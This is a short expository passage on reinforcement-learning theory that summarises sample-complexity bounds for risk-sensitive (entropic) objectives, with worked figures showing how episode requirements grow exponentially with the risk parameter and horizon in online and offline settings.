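Recent theory shows that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose log-mean-exp of total reward is within ε of the best. For S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs at most about

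(SAH/ε²) × (exp(|β|G) − 1)/β²

episodes, ignoring logarithms, where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. Their lower bound has the same exponential growth for small ε. The best earlier guarantee grew as exp(2|β|H).

The return G is at most H. At |β| = 0.5, the exponential e^{|β|G} is 148 for G = 10 and about 22,000 for G = 20. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of the episode, G is 1 however long the episode lasts, and the exponential is 1.6.

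The worst cases are built around rare events. For β > 0, a good outcome has a probability of about exp(−βH) but contributes substantially to the average of exp(βR). At β = 0.5 and H = 20, it occurs in about one episode in 22,000. The agent has to see it repeatedly to tell which action makes it slightly more likely. For β < 0, the rare event is a failure. In the upper bound, Essakine and Vernade trace the difficulty to the ratio Var(exp(βR))/E[exp(βR)]², which also governs the bias of the plug-in estimate.

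Learning from a fixed dataset is no easier. Bahrami and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for discounted tasks under the recursive objective, and both grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ), the risk parameter times the effective horizon. At |β| = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 146 for γ = 0.9 and 5 × 10²¹ for γ = 0.99. A designer can keep the factor fixed over a longer horizon by reducing |β| in proportion, but this changes the agent's objective.

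These bounds concern random returns, where the agent must learn the tail of a distribution from experience. They don't apply to combining an ensemble, which takes K evaluations regardless of the horizon. They also don't apply to K-learning, which aims to maximise expected reward and has a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the horizon.
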